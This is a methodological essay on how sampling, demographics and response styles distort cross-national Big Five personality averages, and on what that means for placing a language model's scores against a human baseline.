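In the 22-country data, 90,591 of the 130,602 respondents (69%) came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Including Ireland and New Zealand raises the share to 74%. When weighted by sample size, the published country means for conscientiousness and openness average almost exactly zero, which confirms that zero is the average of all the individuals rather than of the 22 countries. A country's score in the table is therefore its distance from an average drawn mostly from English-speaking countries.

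The American sample is exactly 25,000 people. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, had 320,128 Americans of the same ages from Johnson's survey, so Kajonius and Mac Giolla evidently used only a fraction of them, though they don't mention it. Including all 320,128 would have raised the four countries' share of respondents to 91%.

This decision changes the average against which countries are compared. If the 25,000 are typical of the rest, including everyone would have lowered the overall openness mean by about 0.15 SDs and raised the conscientiousness mean by about 0.14. German respondents would then have been 0.40 SDs above the "international" average on openness instead of 0.25.

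Giving each of the 22 countries equal weight would shift the average again, lowering agreeableness by 0.09 SDs and neuroticism by 0.10 and raising openness by 0.07. These shifts are small compared with the differences between individuals, but as large as many of the differences between countries. The equal-weight average is better for statements about countries. For statements about individuals, neither average represents the world's population, and "mostly American, British, Canadian and Australian volunteers" is a more accurate label than "international".

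The four countries aren't interchangeable either. Americans scored 0.43 SDs higher than Britons on conscientiousness and 0.31 lower on openness.

A sample that covers many countries can still come mostly from a few. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a human dataset with 212,625 Americans, 21,798 Canadians, 16,489 Britons and 10,400 Australians, and states that its geographical diversity makes the findings general across cultures. It also reports an average agreeableness of about 2.92. Human samples usually average well above 3 on this trait, so someone may have forgotten to reverse-score the negatively worded items.

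### Where the datasets disagree

If these country means reflect real national differences, they should resemble the means from earlier studies. Kajonius and Mac Giolla compared theirs with McCrae and Terracciano's observer ratings for the 16 countries that both studies covered. The correlations were .54 for openness, .39 for conscientiousness, .38 for extraversion, .34 for neuroticism and .32 for agreeableness.

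The paper marks all of these except agreeableness as statistically significant, which seems to be a mistake. With 16 countries, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only openness qualifies. The 95% interval for conscientiousness runs from about −.13 to .74, so the data are compatible with both good agreement and none.

Taken at face value, the correlations suggest that real differences and errors are of similar size. If two studies measure the same national differences with equal and unrelated errors, the correlation between them estimates the share of variance in country means that is real. The 22 conscientiousness means have an SD of 0.17, so with a correlation of .39, real differences would have an SD of about 0.11 and errors an SD of about 0.14. This calculation may overstate the errors, because observer ratings and self-reports would not agree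 perfectly even without them.

Random sampling variation can't be the main source of error in the country means. Every country had over 1,000 respondents, so the standard error of each mean is about 0.03 SDs or less. Recruitment, language and the questionnaire are more likely causes, and larger samples would not reduce these errors.

The next table shows how far the average scores of four countries were from the US average in the translated BFI data and in Johnson's English IPIP-NEO-120 data. The differences are in American SDs for the BFI and in SDs of the 22-country sample for the IPIP-NEO-120.

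| Country | Conscientiousness, BFI | Conscientiousness, IPIP-NEO-120 | Openness, BFI | Openness, IPIP-NEO-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | +0.16 | −0.59 | +0.03 | +0.63 |
| United Kingdom | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| South Korea | −0.94 | −0.33 | −0.57 | −0.08 |
| Japan | −1.22 | −0.31 | −0.85 | +0.07 |

Finland scored slightly above the United States on conscientiousness in the BFI study but lowest of all 22 countries in Johnson's data. The BFI sample had only 122 Finns, so its mean has a standard error of about 0.09 SDs. That error is large enough to put the Finnish lead in doubt, but far too small to explain the deficit of 0.59 SDs in Johnson's data. The two studies also recruited differently, since Johnson's Finns had all found an English-language website.

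Japan isn't among the 22 countries, though it had just over 1,000 respondents. Its figures come from *Cross-cultural personality differences between East Asia and Northern Europe in IPIP-NEO* (Kajonius, 2017), which reports raw means from the same survey. Comparing the countries that appear in both papers shows how to convert raw means into the units of the 22-country table. Japan came last on both conscientiousness and openness in the BFI study, but in Johnson's data it scores close to South Korea on conscientiousness and slightly higher than the United States on openness.

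This could mean that Japanese people who answer personality questionnaires in English are unusual, that they describe themselves differently in English, or that the Japanese BFI gives misleadingly low scores. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Kajonius and Mac Giolla list other reversals between earlier data and their own. Scandinavians were the most extraverted in McCrae's 2002 data but are in the lower half here. China and France were above average on neuroticism in earlier data but are below average here.

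*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) compares Americans and South Koreans in four sets of human data from three questionnaires. The Koreans scored lower on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness in all four. They scored higher on neuroticism in three, but the fourth, which covered 22 countries, showed no significant difference.

Kajonius and Mac Giolla regard the reversals as further support for their hypothesis, since countries that barely differ will change places easily. This is plausible for countries in the middle of the ranking but less convincing for Finland, whose position relative to the United States moved by 0.75 SDs between the two studies. If the real differences are small, a shift of that size requires large errors, which could hide real differences as easily as they create false ones.

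### Averages for world regions

A researcher who distrusts a single country's mean might prefer a regional average. Kajonius compared six East Asian samples with six from what the paper calls Northern Europe (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden). The twelve samples included 23,268 people.

The means of the six East Asian samples averaged 0.63 SDs lower on openness and 0.27 SDs lower on agreeableness than those of the six samples they were compared with. The gaps on the other three traits were 0.16 SDs or less. The paper's text mislabels a 0.80 SD gap between Singapore and France as a difference in agreeableness. In the table, that gap is in openness, and the two countries are almost level on agreeableness.

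Countries within a region often differ more than the regions do, except on openness. Norway is 0.41 SDs above Germany on agreeableness, which is more than the gap between the European and East Asian averages. Germany and Finland are half an SD apart on conscientiousness, although the two regional averages are nearly the same.

McCarthy and colleagues also grouped 135 countries by the similarity of their facet scores and found that personality doesn't follow geography neatly. Some neighbours, such as Spain and Portugal, had similar scores, but so did New Zealand and Estonia. None of the three largest groups matched a world region. The United Kingdom was in a mostly European group, while the United States, Canada and Australia were in another with China, Japan and India. A "European" or "Asian" baseline therefore depends mainly on which countries happened to be in the sample.

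Kajonius's table is also useful because it contains the raw means and SDs needed for comparison with a model. Its facet scores run from 4 to 20, so dividing by four converts them to the 1 to 5 item scale. German conscientiousness, for example, has a mean of 14.65 and an SD of 2.27, or 3.66 and 0.57 per item.

### Differences inside countries

Big Five scores also vary within countries. The psychologist Jason Rentfrow and colleagues have mapped them across the United States and Great Britain, and Kajonius and Mac Giolla summarise the results. In the United States, people on the West Coast tend to be more open and less neurotic, those in the Midwest more agreeable, and those on the East Coast more neurotic and less conscientious. In Great Britain, agreeableness is higher in rural areas than in large cities. Within London, people who live near the centre are more open and extraverted but less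 agreeable than those further out.

The British maps use data from a BBC personality survey in which 386,375 people completed the BFI. Their average age was 36, about ten years higher than in Johnson's file, so British means from the two datasets would differ partly because of age.

The Gosling–Potter Internet Personality Project (2025) lists many other regional studies that used its data. In 2022, Tobias Ebert and colleagues analysed 3,387,303 people in the United States and 110,029 in Germany. They concluded that regional differences in personality are robust, but warned that ignoring similarities between neighbouring areas can seriously distort the results. In 2024, Militaru and colleagues associated American cities with higher openness and lower conscientiousness, and coastal areas with higher openness and neuroticism and lower agreeableness and conscientiousness.

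In 2025, Martin Obschonka and colleagues found that people in German regions once under Roman rule had what the researchers called "more adaptive" Big Five patterns, as well as better health and well-being, than people in other German regions. The comparison focused on places on either side of the old Roman border, which makes broad differences between distant parts of Germany a less likely explanation. However, other events in the two thousand years since could also have contributed to the result.

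Regional differences that these studies call robust can still be small. Divided evenly among 50 states, 3.4 million people would be about 68,000 per state, enough to detect a gap of 0.02 SDs between two states. That gap is too small to matter when placing a model on a human scale. Regional averages can still be related to voting or innovation, because averaging over thousands of people removes most of the individual variation that would otherwise obscure a weak pattern.

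Regional differences distort a national mean only if they are fairly big and the sample is quite unbalanced. Suppose a region with a fifth of the population scores 0.2 SDs below the rest of the country but makes up two fifths of a website's sample. The national mean would be wrong by only 0.04 SDs. Datasets differ by much more than that for Finland or Japan, so the regional mix of the sample is a minor concern for most comparisons with a national average.

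Regional differences within a country become a serious problem when the whole sample comes from a single place, as with the American universities in McCrae and Terracciano's observer ratings. A sample drawn only from central London could make Britain look more open and less agreeable than it is. Online respondents are volunteers, but they come from the whole country, which gives online samples an advantage over a sample from one campus.

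## How age, sex, education and recruitment change the human average

Volunteers on a personality website are not a representative sample of their country, even though they come from all over it. They are mostly young, women outnumber men, and all of them were curious enough to look for a personality test. Each of these features can shift the sample's average away from the country's. For a feature that splits people into two groups, the shift equals the difference between the groups' means multiplied by the error in one group's share of the sample. If graduates scored 0.5 SDs above everyone else on some trait, a sample with 20 percentage points too many graduates would have a mean 0.1 SDs too high.

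### Women and men

In the 22 countries that Kajonius and Mac Giolla compared, women scored 0.53 SDs higher than men on agreeableness and 0.38 SDs higher on neuroticism. The differences on the other three traits were 0.13 SDs or less. Women made up 57% of the sample, so its mean was 0.04 SDs higher on agreeableness (0.07 × 0.53) and 0.03 SDs higher on neuroticism than it would have been with equal numbers of men and women. These shifts hardly matter, since two of the 22 countries picked at random typically differ by about 0.2 SDs on either trait. The sample would have to be nearly 90% women for the shift in agreeableness to reach 0.2 SDs.

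An uneven sex ratio can distort comparisons between countries more, because one sample may have too many women and the other too few. Women were 35% of the Indian respondents and 66% of the Filipino ones, and the Indian sample scored 0.19 SDs higher on agreeableness. Adjusting both samples to half women, using each country's own sex difference, raises the Indian mean by 0.06 SDs and lowers the Filipino mean by the same amount, which widens the gap to 0.30 SDs.

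The adjustment has to use each country's own sex difference because these differences vary widely. On neuroticism they ranged from 0.10 SDs in China to 0.54 in Singapore, and on agreeableness Malaysia had the smallest, at 0.22. The Malaysian sample was 65% women. Correcting it with the overall difference of 0.53 would lower its agreeableness mean by 0.08 SDs, while using Malaysia's own difference would lower it by only 0.03.

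In *Sex differences in personality are larger in gender equal countries* (2019), Mac Giolla and Kajonius combined the sex differences on individual traits into one measure of the gap between men's and women's profiles in each country. The gap was larger in countries that scored higher on an index of gender equality, with a correlation of .69. They speculate that men and women move towards traditional gender roles as equality increases. Noisier answers in the less equal countries could also contribute, since measurement error shrinks standardised differences. Whatever the cause, a correction for sex that works in the Netherlands will be too large for Malaysia.

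All these figures come from young volunteers. They can be checked against the OECD's *How are social and emotional skills distributed in the adult population?*, which uses data from PIAAC, a 2023 survey of adults aged 16 to 65 that included Big Five questions in 29 countries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that women were more agreeable and less emotionally stable than men in all 29. In most countries, the difference in emotional stability was widest among people aged 16 to 24, so a correction based on young volunteers may be too large for the whole adult population. Women also scored higher on conscientiousness in all but four countries, although Johnson's volunteers showed almost no sex difference on that trait.

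### Age

Age can shift an average much more than sex does. In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) analysed BFI-44 answers from 1,758 Americans recruited in 2021 through six commercial services. They estimated how much each trait changed per year of age, holding education constant.

Suppose a student sample averages 20 years old and the adult population averages 48. The next table multiplies each yearly change by the 28-year difference. The last column is approximate because it uses the SDs implied by the study's regression results.

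| Trait | Change per year of age (points on the 1 to 5 scale) | Student mean minus adult mean (points) | The same in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.0185 | +0.52 | +0.60 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.0112 | −0.31 | −0.46 |
| Agreeableness | +0.0104 | −0.29 | −0.44 |
| Extraversion | +0.0043 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Openness | −0.0027 | +0.08 | +0.11 |

On these estimates, using students to represent all adults lowers the conscientiousness baseline by almost half an SD. That is more than twice the typical gap between two countries, and far larger than the effect of the 57% share of women on agreeableness. A model that matched the adult average exactly would wrongly appear more conscientious than the average person.

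The size of the age effect is uncertain. Across the six services, the yearly change in conscientiousness ranged from 0.0095 to 0.0209 points, which would put the student deficit between 0.4 and 0.8 SDs. *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, which pools several datasets, reports that neuroticism was only 0.40 SDs lower at age 90 than at 15. Spread evenly over those 75 years, that is 0.15 SDs for a 28-year difference, a quarter of the figure in the table. The pooled figure is a net change, in which increases at some ages cancel decreases at others. This may explain part of the disagreement.

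Even the direction of age differences can vary by country. When the OECD compared people aged 25 to 34 with those aged 55 to 65, the older group was more emotionally stable in twelve countries and the younger group in six, including France and Poland. Applying an American age correction to French students could therefore move their neuroticism mean in the wrong direction. Older adults were usually more conscientious, though in Lithuania younger adults scored higher.

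Age trends can also differ between groups within one country. In *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults in the United States for up to 12 years and found that all five traits fell slightly. Most research has found that agreeableness and conscientiousness rise with age, but much of it followed middle-class white Americans or western Europeans.

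Average scores can differ by age because people change as they get older or because generations differ. The correction to a baseline is the same in either case, but an old correction can become outdated if generations differ, because those differences move to older ages as time passes. Cohen and colleagues note that openness fell with age among Gosling–Potter volunteers in 1998–2000 but rose with age among those in 2003–2009.

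Age may also account for some apparent differences between countries. In the 22-country data, the average age ranged from 22.7 in Singapore to 29.7 in South Africa. Kajonius and Mac Giolla controlled for sex but not age. South Africans scored 0.26 SDs higher on conscientiousness than Singaporeans. If the American age trend applied in both countries, the seven-year age difference would account for about 0.11 SDs of that gap.

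### Education and family background

Education matters most for openness. In every country in the PIAAC data, people with a university-level education scored higher on openness than those who had only finished secondary school. In most countries they were also more extraverted and emotionally stable. The differences in agreeableness and conscientiousness were smaller and less consistent, and in Austria the less educated group was slightly more conscientious. *Two Forms of Social Inequality in Students' Socio-Emotional Skills* notes that acquiescence is more common among people of lower socioeconomic status, so some of these differences may reflect answering habits.

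Older adults scored lower on openness in most PIAAC countries, but in many of them the difference disappeared or reversed once the OECD adjusted for education and other characteristics. Older people had spent less time in education, so correcting a sample's openness for age and then separately for education would count part of the same difference twice.

Adults with at least one university-educated parent scored higher on openness in every country and lower on conscientiousness in most. Parental education, as well as age, could therefore lower the conscientiousness mean of a student sample that includes many children of graduates. Immigrants tended to score higher than people born in the country on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, so a sample that leaves them out may have slightly low averages on these traits.

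### Who takes part

Cohen and colleagues recruited people through six services, and their results show how much recruitment alone can change an average. Three of the services (Amazon's MTurk, CloudResearch's MTurk Toolkit and Prolific) are crowdsourcing sites, where people choose paid tasks from a list. The other three (Lucid, Prime Panels and Qualtrics Panels) invite members of existing survey panels. At age 48, after adjusting for education, panel members scored 0.23 points higher on neuroticism than people from the crowdsourcing sites, and lower on openness (by 0.20), conscientiousness (0.18) and agreeableness (0.12). These differences are roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SDs, about as large as a typical gap between countries.

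Two of the crowdsourcing sites differed even more. People on Prolific scored 0.48 points (about two thirds of an SD) lower on conscientiousness than people on the MTurk Toolkit, and more than half an SD higher on neuroticism. Each sample had about 200 Americans, about half of them women, with an average age of 46.8, and both groups answered the same questionnaire on the same two days in April 2021. A model could easily score between the two conscientiousness averages, and so look more conscientious than the Americans on Prolific but less conscientious than those on the MTurk Toolkit.

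The mix of participants on a recruitment site can also change quickly. In July 2021 a blogger recommended Prolific to an audience of mostly young women as a way to earn money, and the influx distorted the site's participant pool. Anyone using a baseline from such a site should report the collection date as well as the site's name.

Cohen and colleagues compared their paid samples with 2.67 million American records from unpaid website volunteers in the Gosling–Potter project. At age 48 and with education held constant, the volunteers were more extraverted than participants from every paid service. They were also more open than participants from every service except Prolific, though the difference from MTurk was borderline.

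This comparison does not directly measure volunteer bias, because neither group represents the American population. But the volunteers were more open than samples from several quite different services. Kajonius and Mac Giolla also suspect that their sample was unusually open, since people interested in psychology tend to be open. A model that appears less open than people in a website dataset may therefore be no less open than the general public.

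Removing careless respondents can introduce another bias. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* found that conscientious and agreeable people answer surveys more carefully, both online and face to face. Excluding people who fail attention checks or give up halfway therefore probably removes more low scorers than high scorers on these two traits. Cohen and colleagues excluded both groups, so their averages for agreeableness and conscientiousness may be somewhat higher than the true averages for everyone who signed up.

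### Correcting a sample

The main remedies are separate norms, matching and weighting. This invented example shows how they work. A website sample has 1,000 people. The 800 who are under 35 average 3.4 on conscientiousness and the 200 who are older average 3.7, with an SD of 0.6 in both groups. According to the census, 30% of the country's adults are under 35. A language model scores 3.9.

Separate norms require a mean and an SD for each group. The model's z is (3.9 − 3.4) / 0.6 = 0.83 against the younger group and (3.9 − 3.7) / 0.6 = 0.33 against the older one. A researcher would compare a human test-taker only with the norm for that person's age and sex, but a model has no age or sex, so the researcher should report the result for every group or average the results by a stated rule. Adding sex and education multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer people in each.

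Jackson, Condon and Beck (2021), in *Age Differences in Personality Structure*, studied 369,151 people aged 14 to 90 and found that answers followed the Big Five pattern in young adults but not in older ones. A conscientiousness score may therefore not mean quite the same thing at 75 as at 20, which also weakens the norms for older people.

Researchers can match two human samples by age, sex and education to help show whether two countries differ. For each 24-year-old female graduate in a Finnish sample, for example, they look for one in the Romanian sample, and they drop anyone who has no counterpart. The remaining groups have the same make-up, so age, sex and education can't explain a difference between their averages. But these groups may not resemble the population of either country, so matching doesn't produce a baseline for either.

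Weighting does produce a baseline. It takes four steps:

1. Divide the sample into groups for which census figures are available.
2. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the sample. In the example, the weight is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 for each younger person and 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 for each older one.
3. Calculate the mean with these weights. It rises from 3.46 to 3.61.
4. Calculate the SD with the same weights, because z depends on it too. Here it is about 0.62.

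The model's z against the weighted baseline is (3.9 − 3.61) / 0.62 = 0.47, compared with 0.72 without weighting. Weighting makes the mean less precise because the 200 older people determine most of it. Its chance error is about the same as in an unweighted sample of 390.

If the census gives figures for age, sex and education but not for their combinations, the researcher can adjust the sample's weights for each in turn, repeating until all three match the census. This method, called raking, avoids the double counting that separate corrections for age and education would cause.

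Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample, so it can't make a sample of students represent pensioners. Researchers also need to know each person's characteristics to weight by them. Johnson's website didn't record education or occupation, so researchers can weight its data only by age and sex.

The most serious limit of weighting is its assumption that participants resemble nonparticipants of the same age, sex and education. The two crowdsourcing sites show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Their samples had the same average age and nearly the same share of women, but their mean conscientiousness still differed by two thirds of an SD after adjusting for education. Weighting both samples to the same census figures would leave most of that difference.

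### What representative surveys offer

A survey that selects its participants avoids much of this problem, since people can't volunteer just because they like personality tests. Some of those selected still refuse, so response rates matter. The OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* covers response rates and the quality reviews of each country's data.

PIAAC is the most substantial recent source. According to the OECD's *What are social and emotional skills and why do they matter?*, 16 countries used a 15-item version of the BFI-2, with three items per trait. The other 13, including Canada, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Spain, used a 30-item version with six per trait. The United States and Japan took part in PIAAC but didn't include the personality questions.

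PIAAC has good sampling, but it can't directly supply a baseline for a country. The OECD converted each person's score to a z-score within their own country, so every country has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 on every trait. It did this to prevent comparisons of country averages, because its analyses had found that the questions were not comparable enough across countries. To place a model on one of these scales, a researcher needs the country's mean and SD from before the conversion.

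The conversion preserves differences between groups in the same country, so PIAAC is still useful for checking corrections to other samples. For example, a researcher with a sample of Polish students can use PIAAC's public database to see whether younger Poles are more neurotic than older ones, instead of relying on an American trend.

Unlike respondents to an online questionnaire, people in PIAAC answered aloud to an interviewer, which the OECD warns may encourage them to present themselves favourably. The short scales are also less reliable than the full BFI-2. In a Turkish sample outside PIAAC, *Validation of the Turkish Fear of War Scale (FOWARS)* reports reliabilities between .71 and .78 for the 15-item version. At those values, a true difference of one SD would appear as a z of 0.84 to 0.88.

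The World Values Survey data are much less trustworthy, though they look more convenient. The survey's sixth wave used a ten-item BFI, with two items per trait. After reverse-scoring, two items that measure the same trait should correlate positively. Larsen's *Problems with the Big Five assessment in the World Values Survey* summarises a 2017 paper with Steven Ludeke, which found that items from the same trait correlated negatively as often as not. Coding errors, mistranslation and acquiescence are possible causes, but Larsen and Ludeke could not find one that explained the whole problem or suggested a fix.

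The shortness of the questionnaire doesn't explain results this bad. *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education* used the same ten items plus one more for agreeableness. The scales' internal consistency was low but positive, from .35 for agreeableness to .55 for extraversion. Earlier research found that people's scores were fairly stable when they retook the test, with an average correlation of .75.

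Some researchers kept using the World Values Survey data after the 2017 paper, and one team justified this by saying there was no other choice for comparing countries. Larsen disagrees, pointing to alternatives such as the 2010 wave of the Latin American Public Opinion Project. Larsen advises researchers to stop using the data or, if they have no choice, to use only the data from the Netherlands and Germany, where reliability was satisfactory.

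*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (2019) analysed 29 face-to-face surveys with 94,751 respondents in 23 low- and middle-income countries and found that commonly used Big Five questions generally failed to measure the intended traits. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* notes that the questionnaires work better in such countries when people answer online, possibly because online respondents are better able to answer coherently.

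Researchers who want an average for one of these countries therefore have to choose between online volunteers, who give more coherent answers but don't represent the population, and a representative sample, whose answers may hardly measure the traits. The Mongolian paper describes a recent study with nearly representative samples from 19 countries on all continents. The study's short Big Five questionnaire worked acceptably in all of them, but it was more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement.

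## Testing whether scores from different countries can be compared

Even with perfectly representative samples, two countries' average scores could differ without a difference in personality, because people in one country may judge themselves more strictly, choose extreme answers more often or understand some items differently. Psychologists have debated this problem mostly for conscientiousness, where the country averages look least believable.

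### The conscientiousness puzzle

In the BFI data that Schmitt and colleagues collected, Japan and South Korea were near the bottom on conscientiousness, while DR Congo, Ethiopia and Tanzania scored above the United States. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, checked such averages against signs of conscientious behaviour in each country, including the speed of postal workers, the accuracy of bank clocks, national wealth and life expectancy. These signs correlated strongly with perceptions of national character, or beliefs about what a typical member of a nation is like. Self-reports and ratings by acquaintances didn't correlate with the signs in this way, and Heine and colleagues concluded that neither was a valid marker of national differences in conscientiousness.

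In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012) found that students rated themselves as more conscientious in countries with a lower gross domestic product (GDP) per person (a correlation of −.71) and lower life expectancy (−.65). Within a country, by contrast, conscientious people tend to live longer and have more successful careers.

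A correlation found among individuals doesn't have to hold among countries, though. In a classic American example from 1950, states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (r = −.53), although immigrants themselves were slightly more likely to be illiterate (r = .12). Immigrants had settled in states where the existing population was better educated. Mõttus, Allik and Realo (2010), in *An attempt to validate national mean scores of Conscientiousness*, also object to some of the indicators, such as the accuracy of bank clocks. Very few people look after a country's bank clocks, and those people may be nothing like the average citizen.

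Perceptions of national character are also a doubtful check on the scores. If people infer that a country's inhabitants are conscientious because it is rich and has accurate clocks, their perceptions will match those indicators regardless of how conscientious the inhabitants are.

Despite these objections, the self-reports may still be untrustworthy. Average conscientiousness and GDP correlate at −.71, so they share half their variance. Because GDP has many causes, Mõttus and colleagues think this correlation is too strong to be plausibly explained by personality affecting wealth or wealth affecting personality. They suspect that something else distorts the averages.

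### Judging oneself by local standards

Heine and colleagues blamed the reference-group effect, the tendency to rate oneself against the standards of one's own society. A Japanese student who is ten minutes late twice a year might feel unreliable among punctual classmates, while an equally punctual student in a country where lateness is more common might feel exemplary. The instructions for some questionnaires, including the IPIP's sample form, even encourage such comparisons.

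In a 2002 experiment, Heine and colleagues gave a questionnaire about independence to Canadians who had experience of Japan and Japanese people who had experience of Canada. Canadians appeared more independent, as expected, only when each group compared itself with people from the other country. The comparison group can therefore change the answers, but the experiment doesn't show which group people have in mind when nobody specifies one. The participants may also have compared themselves with a stereotype.

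Anchoring vignettes are a more direct test. Everybody rates themselves and then rates the same fictional people, whom short descriptions portray as having more or less of the trait. Because the fictional people are identical for everyone, differences in how countries rate them can't reflect differences in the people rated. Here are two invented respondents:

| Person rated | Rating by respondent in country A | Rating by respondent in country B |
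|---|---|---|
| Disorganised fictional person | 2 | 1 |
| Averagely organised fictional person | 3 | 2 |
| Very organised fictional person | 5 | 4 |
| Themselves | 4 | 3 |

The raw self-ratings differ by a point, but both respondents place themselves between the second and third fictional people. The correction replaces each self-rating with this position. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions: below all three, level with one of them, between two of them, or above all three.

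*Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to 2,965 students in 22 samples. The same data appear in the 20-country study, which doesn't count Hong Kong as a separate country. The students rated themselves on six facets of conscientiousness and then rated 30 fictional people, five per facet. One of them, Alex, works at least 12 hours on most days and last took a holiday five years ago.

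Students in countries with low average self-ratings did not tend to rate the fictional people low too, as they should have if strict standards explained their low self-ratings. Of the 30 correlations between average self-ratings and average vignette ratings, only six were statistically significant, and three of those were negative. The fictional people also received fairly similar ratings everywhere. Which sample a student belonged to accounted for 4% of the variance in ratings of a typical vignette, compared with 9% for a typical self-rating.

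Correcting the self-ratings changed little. The corrected and original rankings correlated at .86 for the median facet, and samples moved by about two places on average. Some moved much further, such as Estonia, which rose ten places on dutifulness, and Hong Kong, which fell ten on self-discipline. The negative relationships with GDP and life expectancy remained, though some became weaker.

This is good but incomplete evidence against a large reference-group effect on conscientiousness. The researchers had to keep many vignettes vague so they would make sense in every culture, and vague descriptions may not lead people to apply local standards. Ratings of one of the most specific vignettes did correlate with self-ratings across samples, at .47. People might also judge themselves more strictly than they judge the person in a vignette, which the method would not detect. The study covered only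 conscientiousness, so it doesn't show whether local standards distort agreeableness scores.

### Choosing extreme answers

Some people prefer "strongly agree" to "agree" whatever the statement is. This response style can raise a country's average conscientiousness score, because most people describe themselves as conscientious, so answers are not evenly balanced around the midpoint.

Suppose that in each of two countries, 80% of answers are on the conscientious side of a five-point scale and 20% on the other side. People in the first country always choose the extremes, so their mean is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. People in the second always choose the moderate options, so their mean is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. The 0.6-point gap comes entirely from how people in each country use the scale.

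Researchers can use the vignette ratings to measure the habit of giving extreme answers separately from the students' own personalities. For each student, Mõttus and colleagues calculated the share of non-neutral vignette ratings that were a 1 or a 5. Extreme answers were least common in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan. They were most common in several African and Southeast Asian samples, in Poland and in the Chinese city of Changchun. Because Hong Kong and Changchun were at opposite ends of the range, a single correction for all Chinese samples would have been wrong for at least one of them.

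Samples that gave more extreme ratings to fictional people also rated themselves as more conscientious, with a correlation of .70. After a correction for extreme and neutral answers, South Korea rose seven places in the conscientiousness ranking and Hong Kong eleven, while Burkina Faso fell six. Japan rose only three places and stayed in the bottom five of the 22 samples. The correlation between conscientiousness and GDP shrank from −.71 to −.33, and the correlation with life expectancy shrank from −.65 to −.26. Neither remained statistically significant.

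The researchers corrected the conscientiousness ranking by removing the part that response style could predict. The resulting change in the ranking isn't separate evidence of bias, because it follows from the .70 correlation between response style and the original scores. When a predictor correlates .70 with a set of scores, what remains after removing it must correlate about √(1 − .70²) = .71 with the original scores. The researchers found a correlation of .68, having also removed neutral responding.

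The correction is right if that correlation arose because extreme answering inflated the self-ratings, but it removes real differences if conscientious people give more extreme ratings. Extreme answers were also more common in poorer countries, so correcting for them would weaken the relationship between the self-ratings and GDP in either case.

Mõttus and colleagues admit that they can't settle this with their data, but they prefer the first explanation. It has a clear mechanism, whereas it is hard to see why conscientiousness would make people answer in extremes, since one of its facets, deliberation, should make them more cautious. Translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the response styles, because the Hong Kong and Beijing samples differed despite using the same Chinese text. Extreme answering is a better supported explanation of the puzzle than local standards, although it leaves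 most of Japan's low position unexplained.

### Agreeing with everything and describing oneself favourably

Acquiescence is easier to deal with, because it cancels out when a scale has equal numbers of positive and negative items. The BFI-44 is balanced for some traits but not others. If people in one country add 0.3 points to every answer, the country's openness mean rises by (8 − 2) × 0.3 / 10 = 0.18 points, because openness has eight positive items and two negative ones. Its agreeableness mean rises by only 0.03, because agreeableness has five positive items and four negative ones.

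Balanced items don't help against evaluative bias (also called halo bias), the tendency to describe oneself favourably. A person who wants to look good agrees with "Is helpful and unselfish with others" and disagrees with "Starts quarrels with others", and both answers raise their agreeableness score.

Schimmack and Oishi, in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality*, tried to remove response bias statistically. They used answers to 25 IPIP items from national samples of 891 Americans and 952 Japanese people with an average age of 44. Their model treats each answer as a mixture of a trait, acquiescence and halo bias, which it can separate because each affects the answers differently. Conscientiousness mainly affects the conscientiousness items, acquiescence raises agreement with every item, and halo bias raises agreement with desirable items and lowers it with undesirable ones across all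 five traits.

On average, Americans rated themselves more favorably than Japanese respondents did on 24 of the 25 items, and the two countries tied on the other. The more strongly an item reflected halo bias, the more Americans endorsed it (a correlation of .81), but there was almost no such relationship in Japan (.08). The countries barely differed in acquiescence. After the model removed halo bias, the Japanese sample scored higher than the American one on conscientiousness, reversing the raw result.

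That would explain the puzzling Japanese scores, but after the correction Japanese people also scored as more extraverted, more open and less neurotic than Americans. Schimmack and Oishi call some of these results surprising and suspect that the model may overcorrect, because the estimated difference in halo bias was implausibly large. If Americans really were somewhat calmer, more sociable and more organised, the model could count much of that shared advantage as bias. Schimmack and Oishi also adjusted the model after seeing how well it fitted the data, so it needs testing on new samples.

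The same data are evidence against a simple version of the reference-group effect, in which everyone rates themselves against their average compatriot. That would put item averages near the midpoint of 3, but the American average was 1.83 for insulting people and 3.73 for having excellent ideas. The Japanese averages were closer to the midpoint, between 2.45 and 3.56, so local standards might still play a larger part in Japan.

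### Sorting statements instead of rating them

Another way to control response styles is to fix how many times respondents can give each rating. *Assessing personality across 13 countries using the California Adult Q-set* (2019) used a set of 100 statements about personality that people sort into nine piles, from least to most characteristic. Each pile must contain a fixed number of statements, with few at the extremes and many in the middle. Respondents therefore can't agree with everything or put every statement in an extreme pile, and they all have the same mean and spread across the 100 statements.

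The drawback of ranking is that each statement's position depends on the others, so someone who is unusually organised, sociable and calm can't put every favourable statement at the top. If people in one country really were higher on several traits, their rankings would hide part of that difference. Ranking can show that "keeps promises" describes people in one country better than "enjoys parties" does, but it is less suitable for showing how much of each trait they have.

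Sorting leaves some other biases in place. People may still compare themselves with their neighbours when judging what is characteristic of them, which the 13-country study lists as a problem for cross-cultural assessment. They can also place flattering statements near the top. The study describes country scores from ordinary rating scales as moderately consistent across earlier research, so the older data are not just noise. But a bias that affects every rating scale would also produce consistent scores.

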